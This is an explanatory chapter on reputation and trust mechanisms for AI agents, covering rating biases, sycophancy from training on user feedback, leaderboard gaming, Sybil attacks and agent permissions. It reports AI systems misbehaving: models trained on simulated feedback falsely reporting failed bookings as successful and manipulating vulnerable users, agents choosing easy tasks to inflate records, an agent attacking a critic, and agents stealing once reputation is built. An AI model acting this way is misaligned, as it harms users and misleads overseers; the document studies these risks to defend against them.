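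A developer that finds a hidden fault in its own product has a reason to fix it before anyone notices, but less reason to tell anyone. If two developers each have 80 incidents and only one reports them, customers may conclude that the other is safer. Candour can help a developer's reputation only if customers can distinguish companies with few failures from those that don't disclose them, for example through compulsory reporting or outside audits.

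## What do ratings from strangers reveal about an AI, and what do they reward?

Customers who have somewhere to report a company's failures don't have to wait for the company to admit them. The auction site eBay gave its members a place to do this in 1996, since buyers couldn't easily ask around about a seller in another state. At first, any member could comment on any other (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012, *Engineering Trust*). A few years later, eBay limited comments to people who had traded with each other. Each could rate the other positive, neutral or negative and add a line of text.

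Ratings like these can replace gossip. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) explains that a website can show millions of people the same full record of a seller for almost nothing, while word of mouth loses information and gives different buyers different impressions. A shopkeeper, for example, may have a strong reputation with some customers and none with newcomers.

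### What a good record is worth

Sellers with good records may earn more only because they stock better goods or describe them better. To rule this out, Resnick and colleagues worked with a dealer in old postcards who had a score above 2,000 and a single negative comment. He opened seven new accounts, put together 200 pairs of similar lots, and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name. He gave the same service under every name, so any difference in price had to come from the record.

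Across the 198 usable pairs, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established account. It sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new accounts. The evidence for the price difference is only moderately strong, since chance would produce one at least this large about 4% of the time if the record didn't matter. On a $15 lot, the premium is about $1.20, which is worth protecting only for someone who expects to sell many more lots.

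The researchers also planted complaints against three of the new accounts by buying from them under invented names and reporting that the goods were not as described. In 35 further pairs, one or two such complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay. The test was small, and the auction page showed only the number of positive comments minus the number of negative ones, so many buyers may never have seen the complaints.

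### Missing, frightened and bought reports

Mildly disappointed buyers usually say nothing. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins, in which about 99% of the comments were positive. They estimated how buyers had really felt from the timing of comments and from cases where one or both sides stayed silent. The table applies their estimates to 1,000 sales in which the seller hasn't yet commented.

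| Buyer's experience | Sales | Chance of a report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 789 | 67.7% | 534 |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 204 | 2.6% | 5 |
| Very dissatisfied | 7 | 78.6% | 6 |

According to a model's estimates, 79% of buyers were satisfied, but the reports alone would suggest 98%. eBay's own records also show that some complaints are missing from the feedback. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), 1% of 44 million American sales in October 2011 led to a formal dispute, but only 0.39% led to negative feedback.

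Some buyers kept quiet because they feared retaliation. eBay published comments immediately, so a seller could read a complaint and respond with a complaint about the buyer. Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 sales and found that when both sides left problematic feedback, the seller commented second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative comment with another typically did so within a day.

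A site can prevent this by hiding both comments until both sides have written or the deadline has passed. On MercadoLivre, a Brazilian market that did so, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were problematic, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the United States. Brazil's payment and postal services may explain some of that gap. When the freelance site RentACoder did the same, the two sides' ratings became much less alike, but average ratings hardly changed. eBay instead added ratings that only buyers could give.

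Kindness also distorts ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online labour market where the share of five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years. It attributes more than half of the rise in scores to lower standards. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker at least four stars.

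The market then began to publish averages of the private ratings without showing who had given them, and those ratings started to rise too. Workers couldn't tell who had rated them badly, so fear of retaliation doesn't explain the rise well. Employers seem to have been reluctant to damage a worker's prospects, and each bad rating did more damage as bad ratings became rarer.

Some reviewers are paid. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Reviewers bought the product and posted five stars, and the seller then refunded them. Limiting reviews to real customers doesn't stop this. Ratings and sales rose during the campaigns, and one-star reviews became more common after they ended.

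Ratings with these faults can still help buyers. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fits a model to eBay data and estimates that after 25 transactions, buyers can tell a good seller from a bad one more than 95% of the time. The ratings make both kinds of seller look better than they are, but good sellers still look better than bad ones.

AI changes some of these distortions more than others. A chatbot can't give its user a bad rating, and people may rate it more frankly than they would a person who depends on the income. An agent that acts on the open internet could still frighten critics, as MJ Rathbun might have done by publishing an attack on the volunteer who rejected its code. Missing ratings remain a serious problem, especially for advice that users can't judge even afterwards.

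### How much evidence is behind a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to combine reports. If a party has r good reports and s bad ones, its score is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

The rule assumes that, before any reports arrive, every rate of good conduct between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Each report then makes some rates more plausible and others less so. This produces a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion, and the score is its average. That average equals the share of good reports after adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad report to everyone's record.

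| Good reports | Raw share | Beta score | Range with a 95% chance of containing the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 50% | 3–98% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 83.3% | 59–98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 91.7% | 72–100% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 89.9% | 88–92% |

The raw share of good reports is 90% for both an agent with 9 out of 10 and one with 900 out of 1,000. The Beta score separates them, but it still puts an agent with ten good reports out of ten above the one with 900 out of 1,000, even though there is about a 31% chance that the newcomer's true rate is below 90%. A traveller about to hand over her credit card may reasonably prefer the agent with the longer record, so a site should show her the number of reports or the range beside the score.

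Collecting more reports doesn't correct a bias in who reports. A thousand coin sales are expected to produce 534 good reports and 11 bad ones. These give a Beta score of 97.8%, with a range only a few points wide, and the true figure of 79% is far outside that range.

The range is also calculated as if all the reports described the same thing, which is doubtful for an AI product that can change while keeping its name. An operator can allow for this by giving older reports less weight. If it counted each report from before an update as a tenth of a report, 900 good reports out of 1,000 would count as 90 out of 100. The score would hardly change, but the range would widen from about 4 points to about 12.

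### When ratings train the product

Ratings can influence an eBay seller only by giving her a reason to behave differently, but a developer can use them to change an AI directly, by training it to produce whatever earned approval. This training makes the model better at earning approval even if it has no motive to protect its reputation.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, shows how training on user ratings can go wrong. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, including the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

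An invented example shows how the thumbs signal could have weakened OpenAI's existing check on flattery. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The existing signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the existing signal alone favours the candid answer. Once the thumbs signal makes up more than a third of the total weight, training favours the flattering one.

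Two kinds of test then failed to stop the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, offline evaluations missed the problem, and OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style without explicitly asking them to look for flattery. In the trial with a small share of users, OpenAI compared total thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, so it was partly checking the model against the kind of rating it had just trained the model to earn. A favourable result could mean that the answers were better or that the model had learned to please users.

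After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's admission that it hadn't fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not be the only cause of the sycophancy, since OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes in the update may have contributed.

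### A better average with worse treatment

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced more extreme versions of this fault by training small language models on ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. A therapy chatbot encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

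When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

A developer that watched only the average rating might mistake this for progress. Suppose 98% of users approve of 90% of the answers both before and after training. The other 2% approve of 60% before training and 95% afterwards, because the chatbot now tells them what they want to hear. The overall approval rate rises from 89.4% to 90.1%. Even if those users realised what had happened and rejected every answer, the average would fall only to 88.2%, which a developer could easily dismiss as normal variation.

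Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments with real people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Training on the Claude.ai ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined in 2026 would also have risked rewarding harmful answers, since users rated the riskier conversations more favourably.

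### Leaderboards

Developers also compete for public rankings. The best known, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project, and a company called LMArena later took it over. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale like the one used for chess players. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests. Hiding the names keeps a developer's fame from swaying the vote, though visitors still reward answers that merely look good.

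In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the Arena of favouring large developers. The site let developers test unreleased models privately, and Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. A developer that publishes only its best result benefits from luck. If 27 equally good versions have scores with a typical error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, which they could use to train models for the kinds of questions its visitors ask. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which develops competing models.

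LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it wasn't unfair to a company if a rival chose to submit more. It saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't try. It also argued that lucky scores don't last, because a released model keeps collecting votes. New votes do address the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but a developer with 27 attempts can also find the version that voters really prefer, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

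In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation on LMArena's leaderboard, where it reached second place. The downloadable version later ranked around thirtieth. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, and it changed its rules so that a good rank has to belong to a model people can use.

Private testing continued on LMArena, where Google tried out an image model in August 2025 under the name "nano-banana" before announcing it. LMArena has also become a business that sells evaluations to developers, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. It needs a reputation for fairness to attract voters and customers, but it now earns money from companies it may rank.

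### Choosing the easy jobs

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. It wouldn't need to please or deceive anyone, and a tamper-proof record of its jobs wouldn't prevent this because every entry would be true.

Suppose one AI travel agent succeeds with 99% of simple return flights and 80% of complicated trips, and takes equal numbers of each. Another succeeds with 97% and 50%, but only 5% of its jobs are complicated. The second agent is worse at both kinds of work, yet its overall success rate is 94.7%, compared with 89.5% for the first. A site that ranked them by overall success rate would send families with four connecting flights to the worse agent, and would give the better one a reason to turn such families away.

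*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) makes an untested proposal to keep a separate record for each kind of task and give more weight to carefully checked results. In its example, a client wants a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has done far less debugging but has completed 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of them successful. The client should prefer the second agent, because success at debugging is weak evidence of skill at audits.

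### Asking later, checking samples and splitting scores

Operators could ask for ratings after users know how things turned out. A traveller who rates an agent when her booking is confirmed can judge its manners and speed, but after the trip she also knows whether the hotel was in the right city. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on ratings that evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome. These models helped users achieve their goals better than models trained on immediate ratings, and users were also more satisfied with them. The method depends on predicting outcomes well. Ratings based on real outcomes avoid that problem, but they take longer to collect, and fewer people will respond weeks later. They also miss mistakes that users never discover, such as when a freelancer overpays her taxes on an agent's advice.

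Experts can check some of the answers that users can't judge, but they need to choose the sample carefully. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 10% of its conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users and never to anyone else. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain one bad case on average, while 500 conversations with that group would contain about 50. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning reviewers at random, so that agents can't easily arrange a favorable verdict, and tracking how reliable each reviewer is.

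Reviewers also need enough influence to stop a release, and OpenAI's expert testers didn't have it. The company has since promised to block launches over concerns like theirs, even when user trials look good.

Separate scores for each group of users would show how an AI treats that 2%, just as separate scores for each task would expose an agent that avoids hard work. But small operators would soon run short of reports. With 1,000 reports divided evenly among 20 kinds of task and 10 groups of users, each score would be based on only five. Even if all five were good, the Beta score would be only 86%, with a range from 54% to nearly 100%. A chatbot with millions of users has enough conversations for such a breakdown, but its operator would first have to work out which users are vulnerable, and many of those users would rather the operator didn't know.

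## What is a reputation worth if an agent can change its name?

Even a well-designed score is attached to a name, and a software agent can get a new name in seconds. An operator whose agent has cheated its clients can drop the name and start again under another, which economists call whitewashing. The operator can also use many names at once, posting praise for each under the others or criticizing rivals. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman said to have sixteen personalities.

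Whitewashing removes the penalty for a bad record, and good records are worthless as evidence when a Sybil attack can fake them. Human swindlers have long used both methods, but a person needs time to set up a new identity and runs some risk of being recognised. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out that the owner of AI agents can automate creating, running and coordinating identities.

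### Why newcomers pay for other people's misconduct

In the donation game, a donor can give up one hour to save a neighbour three. Public records make cooperation possible in this game, but not if people can change their names freely. If people help unknown names as readily as established ones, a donor can refuse to help, take a new name and still have someone save him three hours in the next round. Nobody helps, because everyone can do the same.

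The community can stop this by refusing to help any name that hasn't yet helped someone. A donor who refuses and renames himself then saves one hour now but misses three in the next round. He gains only if he values the next round at less than a third of the present one, which is the same threshold as with permanent names. But a genuine newcomer, who has done nothing wrong, also misses three hours if he needs help when he arrives.

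In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed a game in which strangers meet at random, can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that in a large community, no equilibrium produces significantly more cooperation than one in which established members treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". If nobody ever made mistakes, a community could welcome newcomers and threaten to stop doing so after the first offence. But when people do make mistakes, someone in a large group would soon offend by accident, and the community would have to stop welcoming newcomers.

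The dues can be small if cheaters have little to gain. On eBay, they were about 8% of the price for the postcard dealer's new accounts. Honest newcomers bear this cost, and established sellers benefit because new competitors have to charge less.

Friedman and Resnick discussed two alternatives. A community can charge an entry fee and then trust newcomers at once, but this excludes people who would gain less than the fee. Or an issuing body can give each person one permanent name, using encryption to preserve privacy so that even the issuer doesn't know which name belongs to whom. Someone still has to check that nobody gets a second name.

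### Which scores false names can't raise

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied Sybil attacks in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005). They treated reports as a network, with a link from each party to the parties it vouches for, and asked which rules for computing scores from the network would prevent an attacker from benefiting from false names.

"Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms" (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows that no rule can stop agents from using false names to raise their standing if it considers only the pattern of links and not who is at each end, unless it gives everyone the same score. An attacker can use false names to copy the whole network, including its most respected member. That member's copy has the same pattern of support as the original, so the rule has to give it the same score. Simple averages and counts of positive reviews have this weakness, as does the basic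 version of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages.

A reputation rule can resist false names if it starts from a party the user already trusts. If you trust Ann with $10 and Ann trusts Bob with $1,000, you can trust Bob with at most $10 on Ann's word. Bob may invent a thousand supporters who vouch for him and one another, but they can't raise that limit because your only link to them is through Ann. Cheng and Friedman gave general conditions under which such rules are safe from false names.

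One drawback of this protection is that an agent no longer has a single public score, because each user may start from someone different. An honest agent that nobody in your network knows gets no score at all. Bob can also still harm a rival by withdrawing his recommendation, if the rival's only link to you runs through him.

### When cheating pays

False names aside, an agent with a genuine record may decide to cash it in. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that handles clients' money and chooses in each period whether to serve them honestly or take what it can and start again. Reduced to its simplest form, their condition is that cheating doesn't pay if

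money it can take < future earnings lost by starting again + cost of starting again + stake.

The stake is money that the agent deposits in advance and forfeits if it is found to have cheated.

Suppose an agent that earns 100 a month can cheat its clients and start again under a new name. The new name would cost 5 to set up and earn nothing for six months, after which business would return to normal. Ignoring interest and impatience, the agent would lose 600 in earnings and 5 in setup costs by cheating, so it has a reason to cheat once it holds more than 605 of its clients' money. If it would also forfeit a stake of 1,000, that limit rises to 1,605.

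The limit depends on the agent staying in business. An operator who plans to close in two months doesn't need a new name and has only 200 in earnings to lose, so it has a reason to cheat once it holds more than 200, or 1,200 with the stake. The stake matters most when an operator is about to leave, because reputation then does little to deter cheating.

A cheat may not even need to change its name. Under the Beta score, an agent with 1,000 good reports and no bad ones falls only from 99.9% to 99.8% after its first bad report, so it is better off keeping the name. Gatta and colleagues compared agents that keep their record after cheating with agents that have to start again. In their numerical solutions, cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations for agents that kept their record. A marketplace therefore needs to punish theft with more than one bad rating, for example by closing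 the account.

### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

A better reputation brings in more business, so the agent has more future income to protect. It also gives the agent access to more of other people's money. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the agent can take compared with what it earns.

A better reputation can make an agent safer or more dangerous to its clients, depending on how much of their money it holds relative to its income. Suppose the agent earning 100 a month holds 500 of its clients' money. Cheating would leave it 105 worse off. If its reputation improves and its business doubles, it could take 1,000 but would lose 1,205, so cheating would leave it 205 worse off. An agent with the same income that holds 2,000 would gain 1,395 by cheating, and 2,795 after its business doubles.

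Gatta and colleagues derive a general version of this for reputations that change slowly. In their main numerical example, an agent earns a fee of 6 cents on each dollar it handles and could steal 70 cents of it. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, the fees on a steady dollar of business are worth 60 cents in total, less than the agent could steal, and a better reputation increases the temptation to steal. If each period counts for 95%, the fees are worth $1.20 and a better reputation reduces that temptation. The figures are invented, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data on real agents. Still, the result gives clients a good reason to limit how much money they leave with even a highly rated agent.

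### What a stake costs honest agents

An honest agent eventually gets its stake back, but it can't use the money in the meantime. If the money could earn 1% a month elsewhere, a stake of 1,000 costs the agent 10 a month, a tenth of the income in the example. The agent may have to raise its prices, and an operator without 1,000 to spare can't enter.

The cost of locking up a stake also weakens an agent's reasons to behave well. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake never leads an honest agent to put more effort into its service, and can lead it to put in less, because business becomes less profitable and a good reputation is worth less. If locking up money is expensive enough, raising the stake can even bring a busy agent closer to cheating. In the simplest version of their model, this effect is never enough to make an honest agent cheat, but they warn that very large stakes might.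 They recommend the smallest stake that deters cheating and suggest paying interest on it.

Stakes also require someone to decide whether the agent cheated, which this model leaves out. A wrong decision can take 1,000 from an honest operator, and a client could threaten to make a false complaint unless the agent gives him a refund.

### Agents and reviews on a public blockchain

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025, has produced a large public record of what happens when AI agents can easily get new names. It lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and lets others post feedback about the agent. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single company can delete an entry. The system started on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and within days on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

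It has three parts. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. Owners can transfer these tokens, so someone could buy an old name with a good record instead of earning that record. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three, so feedback was the system's only evidence of conduct.

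| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
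| Typical cost of posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Few of the registered agents seem ready to do any work. The paper's abstract describes the listed services as live, but the count covers services that agents declared, so the number that worked may be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file. One stock description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 files, almost all on BSC. Such registrations needn't be fraudulent, since people reserve names for later use and platforms register agents for their customers. The platform Nookplot, for example, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts.

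The feedback is a more serious problem. An owner can't review his agent from the account that owns it, but he can open another account and use that. A thousand reviews on Base cost about $2.70 in fees. Over 98% of reviews on each blockchain included neither proof of a payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a common system for small payments between agents, so most had no such payment to prove.

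Xiong and colleagues also found that one review could ruin an agent's average, because the system accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought it to zero. Capping scores prevents this, but even with a cap of 100, the typical agent needed only one more perfect review to reach an average of 90.

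### How far to trust the flags

To find likely Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to its original funder and flagged reviewers who shared a funder, including across blockchains. They could do this because a new blockchain account needs a little currency to pay its first fees, and the ledger shows who sent it. They left out funders that were programs rather than ordinary accounts.

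A shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. A cryptocurrency exchange may send many customers' withdrawals from one account, and an employer or a friend can fund several people's accounts. The paper gives no false-positive rate and doesn't mention excluding exchanges' accounts, so some flagged reviewers may be unconnected. The method also misses attackers who fund each account from a different source. The true share of Sybils could be higher or lower than the table shows.

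Some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a program. Each account gave exactly ten reviews, all with a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. On BSC, a single funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of all feedback there.

But someone who controls many reviewing accounts isn't necessarily trying to make an agent look good. The BSC group usually gave a score of 70, which would be an odd choice for that purpose. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, flagged reviews typically lowered the score by 9 points on BSC and hardly changed it on Base. Some of the flagged reviews could come from automated testing, or from a rating service that uses many accounts. On Ethereum, flagged reviews typically raised scores by 11 points, and by 16 for agents with a valid file and a listed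 service, the agents clients would be most likely to hire. The evidence of deliberate boosting is therefore strongest on Ethereum, where the flagged share of reviews is smallest.

The study also doesn't show that anyone lost money through a false review. On Base, the typical agent with traceable payments had received only 70 cents in total. That is 259 times the cost of a false review, but few people would go to much trouble to steal so little. Agents that handle larger sums would attract more determined attackers.

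### What the designers expected

ERC-8004's designers had anticipated Sybil attacks. An earlier draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, let clients post feedback only if the agent had authorised them when it accepted the task. According to the draft, this would only partly reduce spam, since an agent can authorise its owner's other accounts. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied does not require this authorisation. The change made false reviews easier to post, but it also meant that agents could no longer choose who could criticise them.

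The designers see the registry as a public store of raw reports and expect other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. The deployed software won't calculate an average until the user names the reviewers to include. This agrees with Cheng and Friedman's result, because a score has to start from someone the user trusts. But it leaves the user with the hardest part, which is choosing the reviewers. A traveller's agent that meets an unknown hotel agent has no obvious list to start from.

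Xiong and colleagues object that the services the designers hoped for don't yet exist at any significant scale. They mention one, Helixa, which calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but it helps only the clients who use it. They disclosed their findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised the paper in response to the team's comments, which they don't describe.

### Tying reviews to payments

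To fix ungrounded reviews, Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence that the reviewer really dealt with the agent, such as a payment. The standard already has an optional field for this, but nobody checks what reviewers put there. On Base, 92.6% of the reviews that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. The software would have to confirm that the reviewer had paid that agent before posting.

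This would work well against a rival who wants to post bad reviews, because he would have to buy from his target each time. It would do much less to stop an owner from praising his own agent. He could pay the agent from another account, get the money back as its owner and lose only the fees, much as the Amazon sellers refunded the reviewers they had recruited. Giving more weight to larger payments wouldn't stop him either, since he could reuse the same $100 many times.

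A payment rule also excludes useful reports from people who never paid the agent, such as users of a free agent or a shop that someone else's agent has cheated. It could exclude paying customers too. Of 669 reviews on Base that cited an identifiable x402 payment, 668 cited payments to the same escrow account, which holds a client's money until the job is finished. The ledger didn't reliably show which registered agent had earned the money. A rule that accepted only direct payments to an agent's own account would have rejected nearly all of these reviews, honest or not.

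Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. That limit would have removed most of the weight of the 20 accounts on BSC. But it would also treat customers of one exchange as a single reviewer if their money came from the same account. An attacker who knew the rule could get around it by funding his accounts from several exchanges.

### Limiting the trust that a network passes on

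*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting the losses from false reputations instead of trying to detect them. The system replaces the public score with a network in which each link records how much money one agent is willing to risk on another. A payment goes through only if a chain of links, or several chains together, can carry the full amount.

In their illustration, two honest agents each have a link worth 10 to a group of false identities. The group's members claim to trust one another with 1,000. A client on the honest side can still send at most 20 into the group, however many identities it contains, because every path has to cross one of the two links.

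Each payment uses some trust, which the system reserves until the client gives feedback. Suppose Eve pays Carl 5 through Ben, who deals with both of them. If Eve is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again and she gains a direct link to Carl worth 5. If she is dissatisfied, the links from her to Ben and from Ben to Carl each permanently lose 5. Carl therefore has a reason to do the work, and Ben's recommendations count for less after a bad one.

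Malicious clients could abuse this by paying honest agents and then complaining, to use up the trust between those agents. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by keeping paths short. If a path can have at most four links, each dollar an attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of trust between them. They built attacks that caused this maximum damage.

In another test of the system, on a network derived from Ethereum transactions with up to 10,000 false identities, clients' possible losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for booking a flight but a lot for agents that charge a fraction of a cent per request.

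AgentValve limits losses from Sybil attacks and discourages whitewashing, since a new name has no links. But an agent still has an incentive to exploit a genuine reputation. For example, it can earn $500 in new trust by completing fifty honest jobs at $10 each, then accept $500 in payments and deliver nothing.

The guarantee also depends on a set of starting agents that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. Someone has to choose these agents. An honest agent with no path from the client can't receive the payment, however good its work is. A newcomer can buy its first link from a starting agent, but to be trusted with $20, it has to pay $20 that it never gets back. This prevents an attacker from profiting by buying links and cheating, but an honest newcomer has to pay the same fee.

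### Fees, stakes and who can afford them

An entry fee discourages both kinds of attack. It makes starting again more expensive, and someone who wants a hundred false reviewers has to pay it a hundred times. It can also replace the period of distrust that newcomers would otherwise face. In the earlier example, an agent that cheats loses six months of income, or 600. If every new name cost 600 more but newcomers could find work at once, cheating would be just as unattractive.

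But they would have to pay the fee, which excludes agents that expect little business. An agent that translates documents in a rare language and expects to earn 400 altogether wouldn't join, even though its clients might have no other translator. A stake of 600 would suit it better because it gets the money back when it leaves, but a stake excludes operators who can't raise that much.

A stake makes theft and whitewashing expensive because the agent loses the deposit along with the name, but it deters false reviews only if reviewers also post stakes and someone can prove that a review was false. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could forfeit a deposit if their review is successfully disputed, and that influencing a score should cost more when more valuable business depends on it. An ordinary client with one complaint may not want to risk a deposit to make it, so the system could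 lose more honest criticism than false praise.

Fees and stakes have to be large mainly because clients don't know who is behind an agent's name. If a client can find the person or company responsible for an agent, a new name doesn't free that party from its old debts, and a newcomer with little money can disclose who is responsible instead of putting down a deposit.

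## How can a stranger tell whose agent this is and what it may do?

Delta Air Lines can detect AI agents that visit its website, but knowing its customers doesn't tell it much about their agents. Soon after United closed its site to unapproved agents, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told Bloomberg, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is" (Shaikh, *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*).

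Suppose Lisa has 300,000 miles in her account and wants an agent to spend some of them on a flight to Cancún. Before the airline issues a ticket, it needs to know four things:

- which agent is making the request
- which company operates it
- for whom it is acting
- what that person has authorised it to do

The airline may know some of these without knowing the others. It can be sure that the request concerns Lisa's account but not know whether she agreed to spend 200,000 miles on a first-class seat. It can recognise a well-known company's agent without knowing which customer sent it.

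### What a borrowed password proves

The simplest way for Lisa to let an agent book a flight is to give it her password. The airline can then tell only that whoever logs in knows the password. The table compares sharing a password with using a signed permission, which the next part explains.

| What the airline needs to know | What a password shows | What a signed permission shows |
|---|---|---|
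| Which agent is this? | Nothing | It holds a particular secret key |
| Who operates it? | Nothing | The company that registered the key, if someone checked the company |
| For whom does it act? | The account holder, unless someone stole the password | Lisa, if she logged in herself to approve it |
| What may it do? | Nothing, so it can do whatever Lisa can | The actions and limits that Lisa approved |

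A password also gives the agent more power than it needs. An agent that needs to spend 40,000 miles gets access to all 300,000, and it may be able to change Lisa's email address or cancel her other flights. She can stop it only by changing the password, which also locks out any other program that uses it. If she later says she never wanted the flight, the airline's records may show only an ordinary login.

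Businesses have a similar problem with their own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, which work much like shared passwords. If ten agents use one key and one of them deletes a customer's file, the business can't tell from the key which agent did it.

### A signed permission, step by step

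A digital signature uses a pair of long numbers called keys. The owner signs with the private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If someone changes even one digit of a signed document, the check fails.

Lisa and the airline could use signatures as follows.

1. Lisa logs in to the airline's site herself and sees what the agent is asking for. She approves one economy ticket to Cancún on fixed dates, for at most 40,000 miles, and sets the permission to expire at 6 p.m. on Friday.

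2. The airline signs a permission that contains these terms, her account number and the agent's public key. It sends this to the agent, which never sees her password.

3. The agent finds a seat for 38,000 miles. It attaches the permission to its booking request and signs the request with its own secret key.

4. The airline checks both signatures, the expiry time, the route and the price. It also checks that Lisa hasn't withdrawn the permission and that the agent hasn't already used it.

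5. The airline books the seat, takes 38,000 miles, marks the permission as used and tells Lisa.

A thief who copies the permission can't use it without the agent's secret key. If an attacker takes over the agent itself, Lisa can lose at most 40,000 miles instead of 300,000, and the attacker can spend them only on a flight to Cancún.

Withdrawing a permission is easy here because the airline issued it and can check its own records. If Lisa's bank had issued it, the airline would have to ask the bank or rely on a list of withdrawn permissions. If the bank updated that list every hour, a stolen permission could keep working for up to an hour after Lisa cancelled it. An expiry time limits the damage even when the airline can't reach the bank.

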